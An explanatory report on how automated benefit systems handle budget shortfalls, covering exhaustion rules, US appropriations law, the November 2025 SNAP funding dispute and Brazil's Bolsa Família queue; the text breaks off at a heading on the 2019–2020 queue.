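# Automated allocation of social benefits when the budget runs out, and the human role in finding more money

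## What can happen when a benefit's budget runs out

Automated allocation of social benefits means using computers to work out who qualifies for public support, how much each person receives and who has to wait. Governments use these systems for cash payments, food aid, care at home and medical treatment. Much of the software does fairly simple things, such as comparing an applicant's income with a limit or adding up points from a questionnaire.

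Many of these benefits have a fixed budget, and the cost of paying everyone who qualifies can exceed it. Some people then receive less or nothing unless somebody finds more money. A computer can quickly apply a refusal, cut or delay to millions of people, but only an official or a legislature with the legal power to do so can find more money.

### Entitlements and cash-limited benefits

An entitlement is a benefit that the state must pay to everyone who meets the conditions, whatever the total cost. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, similarly defines entitlement programmes in *Means-Tested Programs* (2005) as those that provide benefits to all applicants who meet the criteria. The state pays a cash-limited benefit only up to a fixed total, so an eligible person may get nothing. NAEYC, a US association for the education of young children,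 explains that a capped programme cannot serve more people once its funds run out, even if they need it.

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, includes both kinds of benefit. Osman, Paul and Weil, in *Calculated Need*, a report for the research and advocacy group Upturn, point out that a person who qualifies for a nursing home has a right to have Medicaid pay for a place there. The same person may qualify for care at home but wait years for it, because states can limit the number of places. Forty states had such waiting lists in 2024, according to KFF's *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services*, and federal law has allowed the limits since the early 1980s.

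An entitlement gives people a legal claim to a benefit, but it does not guarantee that there is money to pay it. US Social Security pays old-age pensions out of a trust fund. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026) projected in June 2026 that the fund would run out in late 2032, when incoming revenue would still cover 78 percent of benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Reform* (2015) interprets the law to mean that pensioners would keep their right to the full amount, but it appears they would have to wait for the rest until the fund had enough money, unless Congress changed the law. GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the federal manual on appropriations law, takes a similar view of entitlements in general. An agency that is short of money could "presumably" pay everybody a proportion for a time, and would still owe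 the balance. The pension fund has never run out, so this has not been tested there.

### From application to payment

The World Bank's *Social Protection Delivery Chain* describes the usual application process. A person registers and supplies data. The programme assesses the person's needs and circumstances, decides on eligibility and enrolment, works out the amount, notifies the person and pays. The budget matters at the enrolment step, where the diagram separates applicants who do not qualify, those who qualify and enrol, and those who qualify but are put on a wait list.

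Missouri's home care programme is a detailed example of the middle of this path. An assessor visits the applicant and fills in a standard questionnaire of more than 250 questions. The state's algorithm converts the answers to 57 of them into points, up to 129, and an applicant needs 18 to qualify. Some answers earn more points than others, and a person who cannot leave their bed gets all 18 for that alone.

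Osman and colleagues ran one Missouri resident's answers through the eligibility formulas of five jurisdictions that use the same questionnaire. The person had had a stroke, had heart failure and severe pain, and needed a lot of help with housework and shopping. They scored 9 points in Missouri, half of what the state requires, and 7 in Washington, DC, where the threshold is 9. In Mississippi they scored 87.5, above the threshold of 50. They also qualified in Nebraska but not in New Jersey. The person had received care in Missouri for years and lost eligibility when the state changed its algorithm.

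Osman and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence that the algorithms are budgetary tools which do not measure need. The comparison shows that the threshold is a choice, since identical answers led to different outcomes. It is weaker evidence of motive, because two states could disagree about who needs nursing-home care without considering cost. Their better evidence of a budgetary motive is the federal requirement that a state show its home care costs no more than institutional care would for the same people.

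Missouri's algorithm is a set of fixed rules. People chose the questions, points and threshold, and the same answers always give the same result. A proxy means test, common in countries where few people have payslips, uses a statistical score instead. It estimates how poor a household is from things that are easier to observe, such as housing and possessions, using weights that analysts have derived from survey data. The score will be wrong for some households even when every answer is true. The World Bank notes that critics object to these built-in errors and to the test's opacity.

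Newer AI, including the language models behind chatbots, has so far been used mostly at the start of the process. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, from June 2026, describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, a Florida plan for an AI check on eligibility for food aid, and work in New Hampshire with Google's Gemini on how people submit unemployment claims. The systems that have rationed benefits in the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Australia are mostly fixed rules, but these can still be hard to understand. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over its home care algorithm, told Axios that the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked until more than a year and a half after it came into use.

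### Five exhaustion rules

An exhaustion rule is the rule, written in law or in software, for what happens to eligible people when the money does not suffice. Suppose that 1,250 people are eligible for a benefit of 1,000 a month each, and that the budget for the month is 1,000,000. The shortfall is the cost of paying every eligible person in full, minus the money available:

shortfall = (eligible people × amount per person) − budget

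= (1,250 × 1,000) − 1,000,000 = 250,000

There are five common ways to deal with it, and they leave different people short.

| Exhaustion rule | Who gets what from 1,000,000 | What another 250,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop paying | The first 1,000 to claim get 1,000 each; the last 250 get nothing | The last 250 get 1,000 each |
| Cut everyone's amount | All 1,250 get 800 | All 1,250 get 1,000 |
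| Rank and fund from the top | The 1,000 highest in the ranking get 1,000 each; the lowest 250 get nothing | The lowest 250 get 1,000 each |
| Queue | 1,000 people get 1,000 each; 250 wait for a place | The queue empties |
| Tighten eligibility | The 1,000 who pass a stricter test get 1,000 each; the other 250 no longer qualify | Nothing, until somebody relaxes the test |

In every row, the original 1,250 people are short by a total of 250,000. Cutting the amount each person gets spreads that loss evenly, at 200 per person. Under the other four rules, 250 people bear the whole loss, and the rules differ in how those people are chosen and what they are told.

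The crudest rule is to stop paying when the money runs out, and its effect depends on the period the budget covers. If the same programme has 12,000,000 for the year and pays everybody in full from January, it spends 1,250,000 a month, runs out of money during October, and pays nobody in November or December. The US government tries to prevent this by releasing money to agencies in instalments, usually quarterly. A cap can also apply to the programme as a whole, as with South Africa's distress grant, a monthly payment for people with almost no income.

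A 20 percent cut is the kind of measure the US government turned to for food aid in November 2025. If the benefit is cash-limited, people have no further claim to the 200 they each lose. If it is an entitlement, then on GAO's reading each person still has a claim to the 200, and the 1,250 claims add up to the 250,000 that the government did not pay.

A priority ranking determines who comes first, and it must be fine enough to separate the people the budget can cover from the rest. Point scores are often too coarse for this. Suppose a programme has 1,000 places, 980 people score 12 or more, and another 60 score exactly 11. The programme then needs a second criterion, such as the date of application or a lottery, to decide which of those 60 people get the remaining 20 places.

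Unlike a refusal, a queue keeps the 250 people registered, with a claim to the next free place. If 20 recipients leave the programme each month and nobody new joins ahead of the queue, the last person gets in during the thirteenth month. Most programmes do not compensate people for the months they wait. The limit on places may come from a budget vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiting Lists in Medicaid Section 1915(c) Waivers* mentions legislatures that do not fund all the home care places for which their state has federal approval.

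Tightening eligibility removes the shortfall on paper, because the formula counts only eligible people. Once the stricter test has excluded 250 people, the shortfall is zero, nobody is waiting or being paid late, and a report on the programme will show a balanced budget. The 250 people are no better off than they would be in a queue. The World Bank's *How Big Should a Social Registry Be?* makes a related argument for wait lists. A recurring list is a sign that the eligibility criteria and the budget do not match, and it puts pressure on the government to vote more money. A programme that rations by budget and allows no list can be worse. The World Bank concedes that long lists also do damage, because people stop applying and staff stop looking for them.

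People can lose a benefit when the test for it changes. Washington, DC, introduced a new questionnaire and a new algorithm for assessing people who needed long-term care, then reassessed 1,591 of them between July 2018 and April 2019. According to Osman and colleagues, 14 percent, or roughly 220 people, lost access to care at home.

The legislature sometimes writes into the statute what happens when a benefit's budget runs out. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), if the statute has no such rule and no more money comes, a US federal agency may decide for itself whom to pay first and whom to leave out, provided that it has sensible reasons and applies the same rules to everyone. The leading case is *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), about assistance from the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The Supreme Court gave the example of 20,000 needy people and only enough money to help 10,000 of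 them in a meaningful way. The Bureau would then have to devise a standard, which could lawfully leave some people with nothing, and make it generally known. The Court ruled against the Bureau, which had relied on a restriction it had never properly published.

The Small Business Administration used this freedom when a drought in 1980 brought more requests for disaster loans than it could fund. It rejected first come, first served and limited loans to 60 percent of the physical loss, among other restrictions. GAO found this entirely within the agency's powers. But a disaster loan differs from a person's only income, so the case is weak support for treating a subsistence benefit the same way.

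### Who can find more money

Caseworkers are the officials closest to the applicant, but they have the least power over the total budget. A caseworker may be able to make an override, which replaces the system's result for one person with a human decision. But if the budget stays at 1,000,000, moving the 1,001st person above the funding cutoff moves someone else below it.

Agency managers can often find more money for a benefit through reallocation, which means moving public money from one purpose to another within the existing budget. US law treats reallocation differently depending on whether the money stays within one appropriation, a sum that the legislature has voted for a stated purpose. Shifting money between uses inside one appropriation is called reprogramming, and an agency can generally do it on its own authority. Officials have wide discretion here, meaning the legal power to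 choose between several lawful decisions. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts may not review how an agency divides up a lump sum. Managers can also use this discretion to end a benefit, as the agency in that case did when it closed a programme for disabled Native American children to use the money elsewhere.

Moving money from one appropriation to another is called a transfer, and a statute must permit it. Congress often gives that permission in advance, with a limit. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, may transfer up to 7 percent of an appropriation, but may not increase the receiving one by more than 7 percent except in extraordinary emergencies. In the example, a 7 percent limit would allow 70,000 more, enough to pay 70 of the 250 people in full or to raise everybody's reduced payment from 800 to 856. The rest of the shortfall would have to be covered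 from elsewhere.

A contingency fund is money set aside for unforeseen or urgent needs. The legislature creates it and sets the conditions for its use, and a minister, the finance ministry or the head of an agency usually releases the money. This can be quick because the legislature has already voted. The difficulty tends to be in deciding whether a shortfall meets the conditions, especially when everyone expected it.

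A supplementary appropriation is extra money that a legislature approves during the budget year. An agency can ask for one and the government can propose one, but only the legislature can grant it. According to GAO's manual, asking for the money does not guarantee getting it.

Decisions to borrow are made at a still higher level. A national treasury borrows under powers that the legislature has given it, and GAO's (2005) glossary of federal budget terms lists borrowing authority among the forms of spending power that only federal law can confer. A benefits agency cannot take out a loan to cover a growing caseload. It also cannot borrow from another agency's account, even for a few weeks, unless a statute allows it. Nearly all US states also have some form of balanced-budget requirement, which makes it hard for them to borrow for running costs such as home care.

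All of this follows from a rule, shared in some form by most democracies, that the executive may spend only what the legislature has voted. In the United States the rule is in the Constitution, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit the government to spending more than is available. An official who paid all 1,250 people in full would be spending 250,000 that no elected body had approved, and taxpayers or another programme would have to cover it afterwards. If officials could do this whenever the cause was good, the vote on the budget would no longer set a limit. But the rule also means that a person who can see the need, and knows exactly what it would take to meet it, may have no lawful way to pay.

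How long the extra money lasts matters as much as who provides it. A single sum of 250,000 covers the 250 people for one month, while covering them for a year takes 3,000,000. A manager who uses a one-off sum to admit people to a permanent benefit will face the same shortfall when the money runs out. Officials who have the power to seek extra money are seldom required to use it, although a proposal in Spain's debate on the subject would oblige them to look for the money.

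### First-order and second-order decisions

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave this division of labour its best-known terms in *Tragic Choices* (1978), a book about how societies allocate goods that they cannot or will not supply to everyone. A first-order decision sets the total amount of a good, and a second-order decision then determines who gets a share. Most of their examples, according to Kirkus Reviews (1978), come from medical technology, where lives are often at stake.

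In the example, the vote that set the budget at 1,000,000 was a first-order decision, and so would be a vote to add 250,000. The five exhaustion rules are all ways of making second-order decisions. A computer system that receives the budget as a fixed number can make only second-order decisions, however sophisticated its scoring. A better ranking may change which 250 people go without, but that number will fall only if somebody supplies more money or lowers the payment.

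Kidney dialysis in the United States is a case where more funding ended the need to choose which patients to treat. In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle had far fewer dialysis machines than patients who would die without them. The New York Review of Books recounts how a committee of seven citizens chose among the patients whom doctors had found suitable. The members preferred married men with children to single people, the employed to the unemployed, and churchgoers and volunteers to others. They turned away people with a mental disability or a criminal record. After a magazine described these meetings, there was much outrage, including in Congress, where a senator from Washington state argued that such a rich country could do better than choose who would die. From 1973, the federal government paid for the treatment of everyone with life-threatening kidney disease.

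By the early 1990s the programme cost 3 billion dollars a year for 150,000 patients, and several bioethicists of the time thought that the country could not and should not do the same for other diseases. The episode also shows that the way a budget is divided can affect its size, since Congress provided more money because people had seen how patients were chosen. It is easy to be angry at a committee that interviews applicants and discusses their churchgoing, and it is an open question whether a points threshold in a computer system would have provoked the same response.

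Theodore Marmor, a political scientist, and Jan Blustein, a physician, make a related distinction between allocating resources to services and allocating them to individuals. In *Introduction to Rationing*, they object to treating every shortage as though it were fixed by nature. They consider it true scarcity when there is one donated organ for two patients. But a month's wait for the only mammography machine in the area results from how people have arranged things, and they say the same of a state's refusal to enlarge its Medicaid budget. They grant that changing a budget is politically hard, but argue that "there is no more money" is usually a claim about what a government has decided, and that one can check it.

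Software treats both situations the same way, as a total that payments must not exceed. It can still help the people who set that total. The World Bank notes that data from needs assessments let a government measure potential demand and plan its budget accordingly. Software with the records of all 1,250 people could report every month that 250 of them are eligible but unpaid, and that covering them would cost 250,000. That figure can only make a difference if it reaches someone with authority over the budget.

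## Food aid in the United States, November 2025: cut every payment or move money

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million people in the United States, one in eight, buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits. The states decide who is eligible, calculate each household's amount and have the money loaded onto a payment card. In November 2025 the programme had enough money for a little over half a month's benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs it, had three options, and between October 24 and November 7 it announced all of them: paying nobody, paying everybody less, and moving money from another programme to pay in full.

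SNAP is an entitlement, so by law the government must provide food aid to every eligible household that applies, but USDA must also keep the total within what Congress has voted for the year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allotment reduction procedures* (2005) let the department reduce, suspend or cancel payments to stay within that limit. Households have no right to recover benefits lost to a reduction or cancellation unless money turns out to be left over. This is harsher than GAO's general view that the government still owes the unpaid part of an entitlement.

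### The October notices

Congress funds SNAP one year at a time. The last appropriation expired on September 30, 2025, before Congress had passed another, and much of the federal government shut down the next day. The states had already received October's benefits. USDA's published plan was to draw on a contingency fund for later months, according to a history of the dispute by Love, Norton and colleagues, a group of law instructors and students.

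The department then changed its mind. On October 10 it warned the states that a continued shutdown would leave too little money for full November benefits, and told them to hold back their issuance files, the lists of payments that states send to the companies operating the cards. On October 24 it suspended all November benefits. It argued that the contingency fund could only top up an existing appropriation, and there was no longer one. A few days later it posted a banner on its website that said "the well has run dry" and blamed Senate Democrats.

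*Timeline of Trump Failure to Fund SNAP Benefits* (2025), by the anti-hunger advocacy group FRAC, lists letters from mayors, governors and members of Congress asking the department to reconsider. In one, Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, to consider the contingency fund, partial payments and transfers from other accounts. A week later, two courts gave the department roughly the same options.

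### How much money there was

The best figures come from two sworn declarations by Patrick Penn, the USDA official in charge of food programmes. The *Appendix* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island contains both declarations and the court's main orders.

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| SNAP benefits for an average month | 8.20 |
| States' administrative costs for a month | 0.45 |
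| Food aid grants to Puerto Rico and American Samoa for a month | 0.30 |
| **Total needed for November** | **8.95** |
| Contingency fund on October 1 | 6.00 |
| Contingency fund after October's spending | 5.25 |
| Part of it left for November benefits | 4.65 |
| Section 32 money for child nutrition, 2025–26 | about 23 |

The shortfall was therefore 8.95 − 5.25 = 3.7 billion dollars. Penn used that figure at first and later said the department would need at least 4 billion from elsewhere. The 4.65 billion is what remained of the 5.25 billion after the department set aside 600 million for administration and the two island grants in November. Judge John McConnell, who heard the Rhode Island case, complained that the government had not explained this 600 million gap, but Penn's second declaration explains it.

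Section 32 of a 1935 farm law gives USDA 30 percent of the country's customs receipts every year. Most of the money goes to school meals and other food programmes for children. Because the law is permanent, the money kept coming during the shutdown. A separate statute lets the department move limited sums between its programmes, and in October it had used this power to move 300 million dollars from child nutrition to WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children. To move money to SNAP, the department would have had to use the same power, and the White House budget office would have had to release the funds. The agriculture secretary and the budget office were therefore the officials who could have found the money without a new vote.

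### Two lawsuits and a choice

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued in Massachusetts on October 28. Two days later, a group of cities, charities, a union and a food shop sued in Rhode Island. Judges in both cases ruled on October 31. Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts found that the states would probably succeed in showing that USDA had to use the contingency fund, and gave the department until November 3 to say whether it would pay at least partial benefits. Judge McConnell in Rhode Island ordered the department to start paying.

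The contingency fund was the easier legal question. Congress had set the money aside for use when it "may become necessary to carry out program operations", and paying benefits is SNAP's main operation. McConnell also cited 2019 guidance from Donald Trump's first term, in which USDA had said it could use the fund in a shutdown. Penn replied that the department had never done so for regular benefits. It had kept the fund for disasters, and spent about 6 billion dollars from it after the hurricanes of 2017. If it emptied the fund in November, nothing would be left for the next disaster.

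McConnell's written order of November 1 gave the department a choice between finding other money to pay everyone in full by November 3 and spending the whole contingency fund on reduced payments by November 5. The department kept its discretion over Section 32, as long as its decision was not "arbitrary or capricious", the usual test in American courts for whether an agency has acted reasonably. The department chose reduced payments on November 3.

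### How the cut worked

An across-the-board cut sounds as if everybody loses the same share, but under SNAP's rules most people do not. Normally a household receives the maximum payment for its size, minus 30 percent of its net income, which is its income after certain deductions:

payment = maximum − (30% × net income)

The maximum is based on the cost of a basic food basket. The subtraction in effect counts 30 percent of net income as money that the household can spend on food itself. When funds run short, USDA lowers the maximum by the same percentage for every household size, and the states still subtract 30 percent of net income:

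reduced payment = maximum × (1 − cut) − (30% × net income)

Suppose a family of four lives on 1,223 dollars a month in unemployment benefit and has no special expenses to deduct. For 2025–26, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments* put the maximum for four people at 994 dollars in most of the country, and the standard deduction at 223. With a 35 percent cut, the calculation goes like this:

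1. Net income is 1,223 − 223 = 1,000.
2. Thirty percent of that is 300.
3. The normal payment is 994 − 300 = 694.
4. The cut lowers the maximum from 994 to 646.
5. The reduced payment is 646 − 300 = 346.

The family loses 348 dollars, half of its food aid. A family of four with no net income loses the same amount, which is 35 percent of its aid. The table shows the losses at other incomes and under the 50 percent cut that USDA announced first.

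| Monthly net income, family of four | Normal payment | Maximum cut by 50% | Maximum cut by 35% | Share lost with the 35% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 994 | 497 | 646 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 694 | 197 | 346 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 394 | 0 | 46 | 88% |
| 2,400 | 274 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

This is deliberate. The regulation, which dates from 1981, states that the rate of reduction is lowest for households with no net income and highest for those with the most. A reasonable argument for this is that the first three families in the table all have 646 dollars for food once 30 percent of their income is added to the reduced payment. A flat percentage cut to every payment would have had to be about 43 percent to fit the 4.65 billion, and the family with no income would have received about 564 dollars. But the families in the lower rows are also poor enough to qualify for food aid, and under the regulation some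 of them would have received nothing.

The rules softened the cut a little for households of one or two people, who kept a minimum payment. NCDHHS's *Update for November Partial Food and Nutrition Services (FNS) Benefits* (2025), a letter from North Carolina's health department to its county offices, shows that a single person who normally received 100 dollars would get 16. A family of three that normally received 200 would get nothing, since the minimum did not apply to larger households. The department warned staff that calling the cut a "35% benefit reduction" was inaccurate for most households.

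USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Benefit and Administrative Expense Update* (2025), sent to the states on November 4, cut the maximum payments by 50 percent. This reduced total payments by much more than half, because the amount subtracted for a household's income stayed the same. Penn had told the court that the $4.65 billion would cover half of each household's benefit, so the department seems to have assumed that halving the maximum would halve the payments. An analyst for the plaintiffs calculated that the states would pay out only about $3 billion and leave some $1.5 billion unspent. On the evening of November 5, the department admitted the error and reduced the cut to 35 percent, though it said it had not done so in response to the plaintiffs.

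The two figures are consistent. If a 35 percent cut in the maximum saves 8.2 − 4.65 = 3.55 billion dollars, a 50 percent cut saves roughly 5.1 billion and leaves about 3.1 billion in payments, ignoring the households whose payment falls to zero or the minimum. For the family with a net income of 1,000 dollars, the mistake made a difference of 149 dollars.

### What the states had to reprogram

Nobody had designed SNAP's payment system to handle a shortage of money. Each state's computers calculate the benefits and produce the issuance file, and a private processor loads the amounts onto the cards. When people buy food, the processor pays the shop the same day and then reimburses itself from a federal account. All states draw on the same funds. Penn warned the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island that if states sent full payments without enough money to cover them, they might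 race to pay their own residents before the account was empty. The processors could also pay shops more than they could recover, and USDA would owe them the difference with interest. The only sure way to prevent that was to block all SNAP purchases, including those made with benefits left over from earlier months.

Reduced payments avoided this risk but required new code. Each state had to put the lower maximums into its eligibility system, adjust the minimum payment, produce new files and notify every household. Then it would have to change everything back. Penn estimated from informal conversations with state agencies that some states would need a few weeks to several months. Some of the systems were decades old, and many also handled Medicaid and cash assistance. The states were already reprogramming them for changes to SNAP that Congress had passed in July.

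Hurried changes can also go wrong. Penn cited a faulty rule in the Texas system that led the state to overpay SNAP households by about $10 million after a hurricane in 2024. Federal law generally requires states to collect such overpayments, even from households that had no part in the mistake.

North Carolina moved much faster than USDA had estimated. It began programming the 50 percent cut on November 4 and had to start again when the revised tables arrived late the next day. Staff worked through the night to reprogram and test the system, and the state planned to send its files to the card processor on the evening of November 6, for payment the next day. This is good evidence that a well-prepared state could make the change in days, but weaker evidence about the states with the oldest systems.

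USDA caused some of the delay. According to the First Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Rhode Island State Council of Churches v. Rollins*, the department took no steps to prepare for partial payments until McConnell ordered it to act on October 31. It had not calculated what percentage of benefits the contingency fund could cover before early November. The calculation is not difficult, and the department had known since at least October 10 that it might need it.

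Caseworkers could not override the reduced amounts. NCDHHS told county staff that states could not pay different amounts or calculate them differently. A household could ask for a hearing if it thought the state had applied the formula wrongly, but states could refuse hearings to people who objected only to the cut. A state that disobeyed an order to cut payments risked losing all federal money for its administrative costs that month and being billed for the overpayments.

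### The argument over the children's money

By November 6 the reduced payments had still not reached people. McConnell ruled that the department had disobeyed his first order, and told it to pay November's benefits in full by the next day, using both contingency and Section 32 money. He also issued a second order on the separate ground that refusing to use Section 32 money was arbitrary and capricious.

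The government refused mainly because the money was for children. About 29 million of them eat a school lunch through the national programme each day. Congress already had to vote about 13.2 billion dollars, on top of the Section 32 money, to fund child nutrition for the year. If USDA took 4 billion for SNAP, Congress would have to vote 17.2 billion, and the funding bill then before it did not include the extra 4 billion. Penn called this a "no-win quandary", in which a transfer would only move the problem from SNAP households to children who eat at school. He said the October transfer to WIC was different because 300 million was small enough for child nutrition to spare.

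McConnell thought the danger to school meals was remote. Child nutrition cost about $3 billion a month, and by his figures a transfer would leave $19.35 billion, enough to last through May 2026. Congress might well have replaced the money by then, and the department admitted it could not predict what Congress would do. Meanwhile, some 16 million children depended on SNAP for food in November.

His estimate was probably too generous. Penn had said that USDA had already released $6.2 billion of the Section 32 money for October and November, which left $16.8 billion. Taking out $4 billion would have left $12.8 billion, enough for a little over four months of child nutrition from December, apart from any balance carried over from the previous year. School meals might then have run short in April, which would still have given Congress about five months to act. Whether it is fair to take money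 from one group in need to help another is a harder question, but here the risk to schoolchildren was later and easier to fix.

On November 4, President Trump wrote on social media that SNAP benefits would be given "only when the Radical Left Democrats open up government". Judge McConnell also concluded that the department was withholding full benefits for political purposes and that its stated concern for child nutrition was a pretext. The post is strong evidence of what the president wanted, but the shortfall in the child nutrition budget would have been real whatever the motive.

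The government also argued that no court could review its choice not to move money, citing *Lincoln v. Vigil*, the Supreme Court case on an agency's freedom to divide up a lump sum. It added that a forced transfer might break the constitutional rule against spending money that Congress has not appropriated. McConnell answered that Congress had authorised such transfers by statute, as the WIC transfer showed, and that courts decide what statutes mean.

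Four billion dollars is about 17 percent of the Section 32 money, and the department's usual limit on transfers is 7 percent. The legality of this transfer depends on which appropriations are counted and on whether the emergency exception covers the account that gives the money as well as the one that receives it. In his orders, McConnell mentions "a percentage" but does not calculate it. He may not have needed to, since the government had conceded at the October hearing that it had the power to fund SNAP this way.

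The appeals court upheld the order for full payment on narrower grounds. The First Circuit accepted that the government had "a serious argument" that courts could not review its decision on Section 32. But the government had never challenged the first order, had chosen partial payments and had then failed to deliver them on time, so the judge could order full payment as a remedy. McConnell had ordered it in his November 6 ruling enforcing the first order. According to the legal database Casemine, the appeals court left the enforcement ruling in place and, while that ruling remained in force, suspended the separate order that called the refusal arbitrary and capricious. Lawyers Weekly's *Appeals* (2025) quotes the judges as saying that they do not take the threat to other food programmes lightly, but that the harm of leaving tens of millions of people without food as winter approached outweighed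 a possible loss of money months later.

### A few hours of full payments

The appeals court issued that opinion on November 9. By then, the states' instructions had changed twice more. On November 7, the government told the states it was complying with McConnell's order while it was asking for the order to be paused. USDA's *Updated Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) November Benefit Issuance* (2025) said the department would make the funds available later that day so states could send full issuance files to their card processors.

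Some states did so within hours. Late that night Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the Supreme Court paused the order for full payment to give the appeals court time to decide. Payments now depended on how quickly each state had acted. FRAC reports that many states had paid everyone in full by the end of the day, while others had paid only some recipients, depending on their Social Security numbers and on whether the state's systems were ready. Many states spread SNAP payments over the month in batches, so of two families with the same income and needs, one could be paid in full and the other not, because of their Social Security numbers. This was close to the race between states that Penn had warned about, though USDA's own message had started it.

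On November 8 the department reversed itself, calling the full payments "unauthorized", telling states to undo them immediately and threatening to make states pay for the excess (USDA, 2025). According to Love and colleagues, states replied in court that they had no technical way to recall files the processors already had. Talwani temporarily blocked the instruction on November 10.

The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government had to pay in full. On November 11, with the House of Representatives about to vote on ending the shutdown, it extended the pause for two days. Jackson would have refused the extension, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump administration again asks Supreme Court to block order*. The shortfall ended for everyone only after Congress passed a bill that reopened the government and funded SNAP until September 2026. The president signed it on November 12, and the next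 day USDA told the states to release full November benefits immediately.

### What the courts and Congress have settled since

The courts have not issued a final judgment on whether USDA may refuse to move money to SNAP when it has the power to do so, or whether a judge can require it to. The government dropped its appeal, as News From The States reported, and on March 2, 2026 the two sides agreed to end the Rhode Island case. According to Democracy Forward's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026), the claims about the suspension were moot because SNAP benefits had resumed in full once there was an appropriation. Love and colleagues also list as unresolved whether USDA could penalise the states that paid in full on November 7.

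Congress funded the benefits only for a limited time. In early December 2026 it was preparing another stopgap funding bill, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Shouldn’t Ignore Worsening Hunger Crisis in Year-End Funding Package* urged Congress to include a new agreement on farm and food policy. *Key Lawmakers Strike a Deal to Delay SNAP Changes* (Schneid, 2026) reported on December 7 that the agreement would delay some changes to SNAP. Delaying those changes would not decide who finds the money when an appropriation lapses.

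The most practical change may be in the states' software. Cortina and Moore, in *Court rulings, USDA guidance, and congressional action on SNAP*, report that USDA guidance of November 13 encouraged states to upgrade their systems in case they have to issue reduced payments again. Faster systems would spare people weeks without any food aid. They would also make it easier for a future government to choose to cut payments, since McConnell ordered full payment largely because the states could not deliver partial payments in time.

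## Brazil's Bolsa Família: an automated queue that depends on the budget

Bolsa Família, a monthly cash payment, is Brazil's main benefit for poor families. About 18.7 million families received it in December 2025, according to a bulletin from the Ministry of Development and Social Assistance (MDS, 2025). When money is short, Brazil usually keeps paying enrolled families in full and makes new families wait, even if they are just as poor. In the United States, by contrast, USDA planned to reduce payments to existing recipients when food aid ran short.

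The law explains much of this difference. *Lei nº 14.601, de 19 de junho de 2023* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023, updated text) sets a minimum payment of R$600 a month per family, a little over a third of the 2026 minimum wage. Families with children or a pregnant member get more. The government may raise these amounts and the income limit by decree, but it may not lower them. Without a new law, it cannot cover a shortfall by cutting everyone's payment or tightening the income test. It can still admit fewer families, check existing ones more strictly, or shorten the time families may stay after their income rises.

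### How a family gets in

The municipality enters a family's details in the Cadastro Único, the national registry of low-income households. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 12.064, de 17 de junho de 2024* (2024) requires the family to update or confirm these details every two years and bars it from joining Bolsa Família while its record contains inconsistencies. To be eligible, a registered family must have a monthly income of no more than R$218 per person.

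Each month a computer system called Sibec, run by the state bank Caixa Econômica Federal, goes through the whole registry. According to A Gazeta do Acre (2023), it automatically checks eligibility, selects families and approves their benefits. The selection rules are in a ministerial ordinance, MDS (2023), which the ministry last amended in June 2026. An office of the ministry called Senarc first sets the number of families that can join that month, based on the budget. The software then fills the places in this order:

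1. Families in priority groups. These are families with a child who works, people freed from slave-like labour, Indigenous people, quilombolas (members of communities that escaped slaves founded), waste pickers, homeless people, people whose rights someone has violated, or people at risk of hunger.
2. Other families, starting with the municipalities where the programme reaches the smallest share of the poor.
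3. Within each municipality, families with a child under seven, then those with a pregnant woman, then those with a child aged seven to 17. Lower income comes next, and the time a family has been waiting comes last.

Income comes late in this order. Suppose three couples live in the same town and none belongs to a priority group. The couple with a three-year-old and R$210 a month per person gets in first. The couple with a ten-year-old and R$50 per person is next. The couple with no children and no income comes last, even after waiting two years, and any newly qualified family with a child goes ahead of them.

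The municipal ranking depends on an estimate of how many poor families live in each place:

coverage = families receiving Bolsa Família ÷ estimated number of poor families

A town with 900 recipient families and an estimated 1,000 poor ones has 90 percent coverage. A second town with 1,050 recipient families and the same estimate has 105 percent coverage, so its applicants come later. This order sends money to places that the programme has neglected, but it depends on accurate estimates. If the second town actually has 1,300 poor families, its coverage is 81 percent, and its applicants are waiting behind the first town's because of a statistical error. Since July 2025, the ministry may also adjust how it qualifies families according to a municipality's coverage. This could shorten the official queue without admitting anybody, because the queue includes only families that have qualified.

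People who live alone face another limit. Once they make up 16 percent of the recipient families in a municipality, no more can join unless they belong to an exempt group or have had an interview at home. The government introduced the cap because the R$600 minimum applies per family, whatever its size. A couple with no children gets R$600 together, but would get R$1,200 if each partner claimed to live alone. *O impacto do aumento da fila do Bolsa-Família e dos Benefícios Sociais*, Faria's analysis for the research institute FGV IBRE, notes that the number of single-person families rose above what demographic surveys could explain. That number had fallen from 4.9 million to 3.9 million by February 2025 (Brasil de Fato, 2025). But the cap may also have shut out people who really live alone and meet every other condition.

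### A right that depends on the budget

The 2023 law calls the payments a right of eligible families but makes that right subject to Article 11, which requires the government to match "the number of beneficiaries and of financial benefits" with "the available budget appropriations". Bolsa Família is therefore a cash-limited benefit. A family can register, pass every check and still receive nothing because Senarc has not opened enough places.

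Families already on the programme are in a much stronger position, because the law provides for payment for as long as they meet the conditions. Two families with the same income and children of the same age can therefore have very different claims, depending on whether they applied in a month when money was available.

### The queue of 2019 and 2020

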